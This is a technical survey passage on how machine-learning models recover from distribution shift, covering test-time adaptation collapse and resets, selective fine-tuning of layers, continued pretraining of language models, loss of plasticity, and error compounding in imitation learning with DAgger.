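Press and colleagues built a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) to test adaptation over long periods. It applies two kinds of artificial damage, such as blur and snow, to each ImageNet photograph. One gradually weakens as the other strengthens. The team set three difficulty levels by choosing combinations that keep the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 near 34%, 17% or 2%. Each run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 updates with 64 images per batch.

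The table compares CCC with an older benchmark of 750,000 images, which presents 15 kinds of damage one after another. "Batch statistics" refers to recomputing the normalisation layers' means and standard deviations for each batch without any gradient step. ETA minimises entropy but skips uncertain or repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. RDumb is ETA, except that it resets the weights to their original values every 1,000 steps.

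| Method | Older benchmark | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

Tent also recomputes the batch statistics, so its gradient steps must have caused the fall from 42.6% to 3.9% on the easy level. EATA avoided collapse with this network, but not with all others. With a vision transformer on the medium level, EATA scored 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% for RDumb.

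The older benchmark was too short to show most of this. ETA looked stable on it, and CoTTA was declining but still ahead of the unadapted model when it ended. Some kinds of image damage are also much harder to handle than others, so accuracy could fall just because the images got harder. CCC avoids this problem by keeping the difficulty constant.

The choice of dataset matters too. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of damaged CIFAR-10 images, Press and colleagues found that Tent had not collapsed even after 100 million images. But *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports 20.1% accuracy for Tent after 20 passes through CIFAR-10-C, compared with 56.5% for the unadapted model. Settings such as the network and the step size probably matter as well.

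### When to reset, and which layers

RDumb works because ETA adapts quickly. On the kinds of damage Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 200 steps and then fell more slowly than it had risen. Accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 steps, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 steps, and 46.4% with resets every 2,000 steps.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, object that resetting on a fixed schedule ignores whether the model is near collapse. They compared RDumb's accuracy in the ten batches before and after each reset. About 40% of resets lowered accuracy, by 11.55 points on average, and the model then needed an average of 214 batches to regain its earlier best. The helpful resets raised accuracy by 4.32 points on average, so across all resets, accuracy immediately fell by about 2 points on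 average.

Lim and colleagues conclude that recovery takes up 20% of the running time, but the share is closer to 9% if only 40% of resets require it. The resets are still worth the time because, in the team's own runs on the hard level, ETA scored 0.3% without them and 9.8% with them.

Their alternative decides at each batch whether to reset:

1. Average the model's output scores over the batch and measure how strongly they favour a few classes.
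2. Reset if this concentration exceeds its running average since the last reset.
3. Restore the original weights only in the layers nearest the output, and include more layers the larger the excess.

The method also pulls important parameters towards their past averages, so the model keeps some of what it learned after a reset. About 38% of these resets still lowered accuracy, but only by 2.50 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches. The table shows the results on CCC when Lim and colleagues added resets to ROID, a method that already blends in some of the original weights.

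| Resets | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| All weights, every 1,000 steps | 49.7% | 40.1% | 15.4% |
| Adaptive and selective | 51.4% | 42.8% | 22.2% |

The large gain on the hard level may come partly from tuning, since the team chose the method's settings using held-out data from that level. The method also takes 60% longer per batch than ROID.

Predictions can also concentrate on one class because that class has become more common, and without labels the method cannot distinguish this from collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that an unnecessary reset does little harm, because a batch dominated by one class would have produced a biased update anyway. In one test, accuracy rose when they made unnecessary resets more frequent.

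### Freezing the teacher

CoTTA and similar methods try to prevent collapse by using two copies of the model, a teacher and a student. The student trains on targets produced by the teacher, and after each step the teacher's weights become 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the student's. This averaging smooths out noise, but the original weights' share of the teacher falls to 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. By then the teacher's weights include the student's errors, so the targets it produces reinforce them.

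Sójka and colleagues therefore keep the teacher's weights fixed. The student can still learn because it has to match the teacher across differently altered versions of the same image. The table shows the student's accuracy with two training losses, one that rewards agreement with the teacher's predictions and one that makes the features of two versions of an image similar.

| Loss and teacher | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
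|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 18.0% | 16.8% |
| Predictions, moving teacher | 27.3% | 7.9% | 1.6% |
| Predictions, frozen teacher | 28.8% | 31.3% | 27.2% |
| Features, moving teacher | 35.5% | 22.1% | 5.8% |
| Features, frozen teacher | 35.4% | 36.9% | 31.8% |

Moving and frozen teachers are almost equally good after one pass, so a short benchmark gives little reason to prefer either. In tests of four complete methods on five long benchmarks with two batch sizes, accuracy was below that of the unadapted model in 23 of the 40 cases with moving teachers, and in 5 of the 40 with frozen teachers.

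### Does the proxy gradient point the right way?

Zhou and colleagues assume in their recovery bounds that a step that lowers the proxy loss also tends to lower the true loss. To measure this for Tent, they divided the dot product of the two losses' gradients by the squared norm of the true loss's gradient. This ratio corresponds to α in their bounds. In the last three rows of the table, images of the same class tend to arrive together.

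| Stream | Measured alignment | Change in accuracy (points) | Kinds of damage on which Tent helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.066 | +23.0 | 15 of 15 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 0.705 | +14.1 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C | 0.171 | +14.7 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, weak correlation | 0.157 | +13.7 | 15 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, moderate correlation | 0.090 | +3.6 | 12 of 15 |
| ImageNet-C, strong correlation | −0.028 | −12.7 | 0 of 15 |

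The sign of the alignment matches whether Tent helps on average. Across datasets, the size of the alignment predicts the size of the gain poorly, although Zhou and colleagues associate stronger alignment with larger gains. CIFAR-10-C has the weakest positive alignment and the largest gain. If the two datasets differed only in alignment, the bounds would imply recovery more than 100 times faster on CIFAR-100-C than on CIFAR-10-C.

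Correlated images probably harm Tent partly because it normalises with batch statistics. If nearly every image in a batch shows a dog, subtracting the batch mean removes much of what the model needs to recognise dogs. Entropy minimisation then makes the model more confident in the resulting errors. Some of the 12.7-point loss may therefore come from the normalisation rather than the gradient. Collapse could also explain part of the negative alignment, since a model that has already collapsed may produce misleading gradients.

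### Vision-language models

The same failure appears in models like CLIP, which classify an image by comparing its features with those of a text description of each class. Kang and Guo found that damaging images makes their features more alike. For CLIP, strong noise raised the average cosine similarity between images from 0.79 to 0.92. This biases predictions toward the classes whose descriptions lie closest to the direction that the image features share.

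On six of the seven such models tested, Tent assigned more than half of the images to one class under some kinds of damage. The table gives averages over those kinds of damage on CIFAR-10-C, where each class makes up 10% of the images.

| Model | Share of the most predicted class, Tent | Accuracy, no adaptation | Accuracy, Tent | Accuracy, CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 43.7% | 23.1% | 70.2% |
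| SigLIP | 76.9% | 40.6% | 26.4% | 67.3% |
| EVA-CLIP | 60.7% | 73.8% | 44.2% | 86.2% |
| ConvNeXt-CLIP | 72.8% | 58.8% | 31.4% | 76.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 95.8% | 35.1% | 12.1% | 58.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 94.6% | 42.5% | 13.0% | 64.0% |

Each kind of damage has 10,000 images, processed in batches of 200, so these collapses took at most about 50 updates. Resetting the model every 1,000 updates would have been too late to prevent them. An average can also hide a large drop on some images. Tent raised the average accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 over all 15 kinds of damage from 61.2% to 62.0%, but lowered its accuracy on noisy images from 44.7% to 24.0%.

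CAMA, Kang and Guo's remedy, also minimises entropy but adds a penalty when the average prediction in a batch departs from estimated class frequencies. It estimates these frequencies from the first few batches and then keeps them fixed, which suits benchmarks with equally common classes. When images of one class arrive together, CAMA needs a memory of earlier images.

*CLIPTTA* (2025) gives another explanation: entropy minimisation conflicts with the way CLIP learned to match images with captions. This conflict may contribute to collapse, but it can't be the only cause, because ordinary ImageNet classifiers collapse too. Collapse also occurs in models that label every part of an image. In *Towards Continual Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2026), Tent fell further below the unadapted model with each pass through street scenes and aerial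 images, and remained stable only with small step sizes.

Methods that adapt to each image separately avoid this build-up of errors, but the gradient update may achieve little. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) reports that nearly all the gain of one such method came from selecting confident views of the image, and that the gradient update made no statistically detectable difference.

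### Language models that learn from their own votes

A language model can train without labels by answering a problem several times and rewarding the answers that agree with the majority. The reward is highest when all the answers agree, even if they are wrong. This method can still work well. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites a case in which it raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model's majority answers from 66.4% to 85.2% on a mathematics test.

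Longer training without labels often reverses the initial gain in accuracy. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward tested that was based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its own answers. The timing of the fall depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched correctness. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), only a model specialised in mathematics stayed stable when rewarded for matching the majority vote of its own answers, and even that model collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

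In the extreme case, the model collapses to giving the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) explains why this happens only when training uses many problems. The problems share the model's parameters, so reinforcing an answer to one makes that answer slightly more likely on the others, and with enough problems these small effects add up to collapse. In Ding's simplified model, halving the strength of this coupling allows roughly four times as many problems before collapse. In a small language model, removing the shared direction also prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back.

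When there are few problems, a model can settle on a single answer to each without harm. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) trained a model on 30 competition problems until it gave a single answer to nearly every one, yet its accuracy stayed high. The paper suggests that learning stops once the votes are unanimous. For larger collections, *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) adds a reward for novel reasoning, which helps preserve correct answers when the majority is wrong.

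### Fast adaptation or a safe return

Protection against collapse usually reduces accuracy somewhat in the short run. EATA's penalty for moving away from the original weights lowered accuracy by 2 points on the older image benchmark, but on the medium level of CCC, accuracy was 35.4% with the penalty and 1.1% without it. Recomputing only the batch statistics accumulates no errors, but its accuracy on the easy level was 6.7 points below RDumb's.

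A reset limits how long a failure can last, but not how severe it is. With 64 images per batch and a reset every 1,000 steps, a model that collapses soon after a reset could misclassify most of the next 60,000 images. The original model it returns to may also be inaccurate, since the original ResNet-50 gets only 1.5% right on the hard level. Resetting also doesn't guarantee that adaptation is better than no adaptation. With a Swin transformer on that level, RDumb scored 8.0% and the unadapted model scored 9.3%.

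A frozen teacher gives the student a fixed reference but limits how far it can adapt. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, freezing CoTTA's teacher lowered accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% in batches of 64, but raised it from 3.8% to 27.6% in batches of 10. The better choice also depends on how long the model will run. A teacher that Sójka and colleagues updated ten times more slowly than usual did better than a frozen one over 20 passes but much worse over 100.

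## How much of a neural network must be retrained after a shift?

With labels from the new distribution Q, engineers can train on the true loss instead of a proxy. But a large network usually has far more parameters than there are new labels. Updating every parameter can overwrite useful knowledge from P, while updating too few can leave the network unable to do the new task.

### Retraining only the last layer

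The lower layers of a classifier turn an input into features, and the last layer adds these up with a set of weights for each class. Last-layer retraining changes only those weights:

1. Train the whole network on the source data in the usual way.
2. Freeze the lower layers and compute the features of a small labelled set in which every group is equally common.
3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one to these features.

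Retraining only the last layer is ordinary logistic regression, which takes minutes even for a million images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed it in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, after finding that networks which rely on misleading features often learn the right ones too. A network trained on the usual Waterbirds photographs classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly. With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network reached 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

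The table shows accuracy on the worst group. Unlike group DRO, last-layer retraining needs group labels only for the small set.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (CelebA) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MultiNLI) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

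Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points. A new last layer also can't use features that the network never learned well. When an image's shape and texture suggested different objects, an ImageNet network classified it by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images without their usual textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those images reached 81.4%.

Later studies found that retraining helped even when the held-out examples came from the same unbalanced distribution as the training data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found evidence against its initial hypothesis, neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge to one point. The features had not collapsed even after three times the usual amount of training. If they had, common groups would have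 determined where that point lay, and fresh examples might have undone the bias.

The team then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the common ones, separately for the original training and the retraining, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining helped significantly only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. Some methods achieve this balance without group labels. One weights each example by e^(−γp), with a correction for class size, where p is the original network's probability for the correct label. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. The original network makes most of its mistakes on rare groups, so their examples get more weight.

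### Why retraining everything can do harm

New labels often cover only some of the new conditions. For example, they may all come from the first hospital to send in its records. Full fine-tuning, which continues training all the parameters, can then make the model worse under the other conditions. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why by analyzing linear networks.

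Suppose a model predicts v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ produce the feature and v is the last layer. Pretraining has set b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the right answer on the new task is 2x₁ + 2x₂. All the new training examples have x₂ = 0.

- Retraining only the last layer gives v = 2, which is right for every input.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2, while b₂ receives no gradient and stays at 1. With small steps, training ends at v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.60. The model fits the training examples perfectly, but on other inputs it predicts 1.25x₂ where the answer is 2x₂.

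Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. They prove that when the pretrained features are good enough and the last layer starts from random or zero weights, the error on inputs unlike the training examples stays above a positive limit at every step of fine-tuning, so stopping early does not remove that error. They propose fitting the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so the gradient is zero and the weights don't change.

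The three methods were tested on image classifiers. Each classifier was trained on labeled images from one distribution, then tested on images from that distribution and others.

| Test images | All layers | Last layer only | Last layer, then all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the labels (average of 6) | 85.1% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| Other distributions (average of 10) | 59.3% | 66.2% | 68.9% |
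| Rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 92.3% | 82.7% | 93.5% |
| Trained on sketches, tested on photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5% | 79.7% | 80.7% |

Full fine-tuning was more accurate than last-layer training on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, where the shift is small, and less accurate on the other eight. The evidence that fitting the last layer before full fine-tuning helps is stronger than the evidence for why it helps. On one dataset, fine-tuning moved the features of images from the training distribution only 13% further than those of other images. Fitting the last layer first made both movements about 17 to 19 times smaller.

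### The best layers depend on the shift

The last layer isn't always the right one to retrain. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained one part of a network at a time on a small labelled sample from Q. For CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 damaged images, compared with 50,000 in the original training set.

| Shift | Best part to retrain | No retraining | Whole network | Best part |
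|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged CIFAR-10 images | First block | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% |
| New kinds of object in each class | Middle block | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10 labels in reverse order | Last layer | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% |
| Tumour images from a new hospital | First layer | 86.2% | 92.3% | 95.6% |
| Satellite images from other regions and years | Last three blocks | 35.5% | 38.9% | 44.9% |

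Which layer of a two-layer network must be retrained can depend on the shift. Suppose every input x becomes Ax, as under some kinds of blur, and A has an inverse. If the first layer multiplies its input by B, changing B to BA⁻¹ gives the second layer exactly what it received before. If the inputs stay the same but every output should be t times as large, multiplying the last layer by t is enough. In each case, changing only the other layer may not be enough.

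Lee and colleagues also created shifts inside a network by adding noise to one block of weights. When the noise was in the first block, retraining only that block restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining the whole network and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer.

Trying each block in turn requires one training run per block and enough labels to choose between them. Another method needs only one run and takes larger steps on parameters whose gradients are large relative to their size. It did at least as well as full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the comparison. On CIFAR-10, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as the number of new labels grew. Restricting the update can matter even more without labels. With one entropy-based method on damaged ImageNet images, accuracy ended at 1.8% after adapting all layers and at 49.0% after adapting only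 the first block.

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues, 2026) extends this pattern to larger models but also shows its limits. The study tested five robot models, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters, that turn camera images and instructions into movements. Changes in appearance mainly required updates to the vision part, while reworded instructions mainly required updates to the language part. Unfamiliar objects required updates to both the vision part and the part that produces movements.

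When all the changes came at once, updating only the most affected part of the 7-billion-parameter model gave a 56.1% success rate in simulation. Spreading the same number of trainable parameters evenly gave 62.4%, and dividing them according to each part's estimated need gave 73.4%, close to the 74.6% from full fine-tuning. Estimating the need took only ten unlabelled observations, but retraining used 20 demonstrations per task.

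On a real robot arm given reworded instructions, a selective method that trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning succeeded in 21 of 30 attempts, compared with 22 for full fine-tuning. Training a similar number of parameters spread evenly across the network succeeded in only 7. In new scenes not used in retraining, the selective method succeeded in 11 to 23 of 30 attempts and full fine-tuning in 2 to 11. Every method trained for ten passes through the data, so full fine-tuning might have done better with fewer.

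### When a small update is not enough

An update of almost the same relative size was much less useful in a study of airflow. In *How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?*, Pochinapeddi, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the flow around wing sections in place of a slow numerical simulation. They pretrained it on 254,909 simulations of conventional sections, then adapted it to sections of a different design. A second target also changed the physics by modelling where smooth flow becomes turbulent. The table gives the error in predicted lift after training on 1,000 new simulations.

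| Method | Parameters trained | New shapes | New shapes and physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0% | 0.4951 | 0.3300 |
| Normalisation and output layers | 0.05% | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| New network from scratch | 100% | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
| Frozen network with adapters | 5% extra | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (decoder) | 35% | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |

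The 0.05% update removed most of the initial error, but so did training a new network on the same 1,000 simulations. The difference between their errors, 0.0602 and 0.0605, is meaningless because other random starting weights raised the from-scratch error as high as 0.0693. Rescaling the old features was therefore not enough to benefit from the 254,909 old simulations.

The adapters are small extra layers that learn to recombine the frozen features. They achieved 83% of full fine-tuning's improvement over a new network on the first target and 93% on the second. The same adapters on a frozen network with random weights had errors above 0.11, so the old features were useful. Adapting to the shift required recombining features throughout the network, but mostly did not require replacing them.

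Pretraining also helps less when there is more new data. With 1,000 new simulations, the fine-tuned network was as accurate on the new shapes as one trained from scratch on about 3,250, and as accurate on the target with new physics as one trained on about 2,580. With 5,000, training from scratch took only 1.56 times as many simulations to match the fine-tuned network on the new shapes, and 1.86 times as many on the new physics. With all 36,412 simulations of the new shapes, pretraining made almost no difference, and the two networks' errors were 0.0262 and 0.0266. Spreading the 1,000 simulations over 851 shapes, instead of running many flow conditions on a few, also lowered the fine-tuned network's average error from 0.0377 to 0.0342.

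The robot and airflow results suggest that the number of parameters in an update matters less than whether the old features still distinguish inputs that need different answers, and whether the update changes the part of the network where the error arises. Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *When is Fine-Tuning Scalable?*, prove a version of the first condition for a toy transformer. It divides the input space into small cells and groups those that share an output. With 64 cells in four groups, a new task that keeps the groups requires only four new values, but a task that needs different answers within a group requires more. For sufficiently regular functions of d variables, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε new values instead of 1/ε^d. With ε = 0.1 and d = 5, that is about 10 instead of 100,000. The theorem does not cover how many labelled examples are needed to fit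 these values.

Engineers can test the first condition by fitting a new last layer on a balanced sample. If the new layer performs poorly, earlier layers may still contain the information it needs. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and that fitting a classifier to features from all layers raised worst-group accuracy. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the final layers of a frozen image transformer become less useful as the shift grows, while intermediate layers lose less of their usefulness. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) reports that the final layers were the best again after full fine-tuning.

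### Keeping language models up to date

Language models face continual shift because new events, software and topics appear every month. Training a new model each time is too expensive, so developers use continued pretraining, which resumes the original training on newer text. To study this, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, trained models with 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly collections of web pages in order, from May 2013 to July 2024. They measured how well each version predicted unseen pages from every month.

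Models trained only on the latest month predicted that month's pages well but became much worse at predicting pages from a few years earlier. Replay, which mixes in older pages, prevented most of this forgetting. A model trained with replay and a learning rate that fell over the years nearly matched a series of models retrained from scratch about every two years. It used 440 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in total, while the series used 1.16 trillion and so needed 2.6 times as much compute.

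Too much replay slows the learning of new text. If training is divided equally among all the months seen so far, the hundredth month gets only 1% of it. The best amount of replay also depends on the subject. Replay made models worse on programming questions from Stack Overflow and on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing software library, but better on mathematics and on documentation for NumPy, a more stable library. *When to Review* (2026) proposes choosing individual texts to replay, so that the ones the model predicts badly return sooner.

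In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open-weight models with web text from after each model's original training. To track individual facts, they asked each model multiple-choice questions about the news before and after the update. "Gained" is the share of all questions that a model got wrong before the update and right afterwards, and "lost" is the reverse.

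| Model | Older events: gained | Older events: lost | Recent events: gained | Recent events: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 7.8% | 5.7% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| OLMo2-1B | 15.1% | 11.7% | 11.3% | 8.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2.9% | 4.0% | 6.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.2% | 10.8% | 8.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |

On average, accuracy rose by 4.1 points on recent events and 0.5 points on older ones. These averages support the paper's title, which describes updates "without catastrophic forgetting", but they include many individual losses. Some of the individual gains and losses are probably due to guessing. On true-or-false questions, the average gain was larger for older events (5.4 points) than for recent ones (4.6), so part of the gain must come from something other than news the models had never seen. The updated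 models' advantage was larger for more recent events, which means the original models fell further behind with time.

For these updates, 6 billion tokens of high-quality text worked as well as a broader selection of 40 billion, and most of the improvement came in the first third of training. Average accuracy on 13 general tests changed by at most one point. Training small added matrices while freezing the original weights (LoRA) matched updating every weight, if the matrices were large enough. But the best learning rate for new facts differed about tenfold from the best one for general ability.

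Öncel and colleagues found much less forgetting than Li and colleagues found in models trained without replay. They attribute this to the overlap between old and new web text, since 60% to 70% of the web addresses in their new collections had appeared in earlier ones. Li and colleagues' monthly collections probably overlapped too, so the length of the experiment may matter more. Öncel and colleagues made one update covering less than a year and a half, while Li and colleagues made 113 updates covering 11 years.

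### Losing the ability to learn

After many shifts, a network can also become slower at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, which reduces performance on earlier tasks, loss of plasticity affects performance on the latest task.

In the main experiment, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained one network on a long sequence of tasks (*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, 2024). Each task was to tell apart two ImageNet classes, using 1,200 training images. The tasks did not get harder, but accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier. Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the features became less varied.

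Penalising large weights slowed the decline, especially when combined with small random changes to the weights. Dohare and colleagues' own method, continual backpropagation, maintained accuracy over thousands of tasks by repeatedly reinitialising a small fraction of the least useful units. Farias and Jozefiak similarly reset inactive neurons. These methods reset only the parts of the network that contribute least, so they discard much less than starting from scratch. However, Dohare and colleagues measured accuracy on each task right after the network had trained on it, so their results do not show how much it retained from earlier tasks.

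It is less clear how much this matters for large language models, since the decline that Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found began later in larger models. Öncel and colleagues report that models with more original training per parameter tended to learn less from an update. The rank correlation was −0.63, but this is weak evidence that long training itself was the cause, because there were only six models and they also differed in design and training data.

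## How do shift and recovery differ when a model's actions affect its data?

A model's output can affect the data it later receives. For example, if Instacart's app hides an item, nobody orders it and the company gets no new label for it. Retraining changes both the model and its future data, so recovery depends on how the two affect each other.

### Why small errors compound

In imitation learning, a model learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person steering a car. Plain imitation, or behaviour cloning, uses each recorded situation as an input and the expert's action as its label, so the training data includes only situations the expert reached. After one mistake, the model may be in a situation the expert never reached, where further mistakes are more likely.

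Let T be the number of steps in the task (the horizon), and let the loss at each step be between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the model's action differs from the expert's in situations the expert reaches.

1. The probability that the model departs from the expert at least once in T steps is at most Tε.
2. After the first departure, nothing limits the later errors, so the extra cost can be as high as T.

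The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. With ε = 0.1% and T = 100, this bound is 10. For a task twice as long, it is 40.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which the error does grow like this. A model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, and one mistake makes all later answers wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With ε = 0.1%, the expected number of wrong answers is 4.7 in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. If the model always received the correct previous item, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

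### Corrections on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects labels where the learner actually goes:

1. Train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and return to step 2.

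Now let ε be the average error rate on the learner's own states, and let u be the most extra cost that a single wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. As in Christiano's low-stakes argument, we can replace the expert's decisions with the learner's one at a time and add up the changes in cost. The learner takes Tε wrong actions on average over T steps, so the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5 and the same ε and T as before, this is 0.5 instead of 10.

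The recoverability condition is that u is small, as it is for a driver who drifts towards the verge and can steer back within a few steps. If the driver can go off a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. DAgger also needs a policy that can imitate the expert on all the collected states, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that the improved bounds assume this. The proof treats each round of training as one step of an online learner with low regret, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT.

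Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Plain imitation did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a Mario game, the plain imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less in reading handwritten words, where the only input that depended on the model was its prediction of the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with plain imitation to 85.5% with DAgger.

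### What the 2024 result changed

The quadratic bound assumes that mistakes are spread over as many runs as possible. If they occur together in a few runs, the probability of any departure is much lower than Tε. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) bounds that probability directly for imitation trained with the logarithmic loss.

The argument is short when all policies are deterministic. A policy that departs from the expert in a share p of runs has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of matching all n recordings. With M candidate policies, it follows that with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches all the recordings has

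p ≤ ln(M/δ)/n

For a million policies, 1,000 recordings and δ = 5%, p is at most 1.7%, however long the task is. The extra cost is then at most 1.7 for 100 steps and 3.4 for 200, so the bound grows linearly with the number of steps. If we use 1.7% as the error rate per step, the older bound gives 170 for 100 steps, more than the maximum possible cost.

This result requires a deterministic expert, a set of candidates that includes the expert's policy, and a learner that uses the same policy at every step. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, ln M grows in proportion to T and the quadratic growth returns. Quadratic growth can also be unavoidable when the expert acts randomly. Foster and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, DAgger cannot improve on plain imitation for the same number of labelled runs. In their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the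 loss relative to the expert did not grow with the horizon after they normalised the rewards.

Later work explains why corrections can still help. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead of labelled runs. Their variant of DAgger runs the current policy, asks for a label on one randomly chosen state, and updates. With N labels and costs of up to 1 per step, the bounds on extra cost are, with constants dropped:

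- Plain imitation: T² · ln M/N
- Their variant: uT · ln M/N

With T = 1,000 and u = 5, the second bound is 200 times lower, or 67 times lower if a requested label costs three times as much as a recorded one. The measured advantage was much smaller. On several simulated movement tasks of 1,000 steps, the variant matched or beat plain imitation with half as many labels. The comparison also doesn't account for running the policy to obtain each label.

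Another reason is that the learner may be unable to represent the expert's policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that errors can then grow with the horizon even under the logarithmic loss, the usual loss for training language models. For sequences of 500 steps, if the best available model is at a squared distance of 0.001 from the expert, training may select one at about 0.5, ignoring constant factors. They prove that this growth affects every objective that sums losses over steps, including those that DAgger-like methods use.

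Experiments support this explanation. In *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), where the learner saw less than its teacher, plain imitation got much worse as the horizon rose from 50 to 450 steps, while DAgger declined less. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to push objects aside until it could grasp a target. The teacher had the position of every object, but the arm often blocked the student's view. With 26,373 labels in each case, the student succeeded in 87.8% of 511 simulated scenes when some of the labels were for states it had reached itself, and in 66.7% when all of them were for states the teacher had reached.

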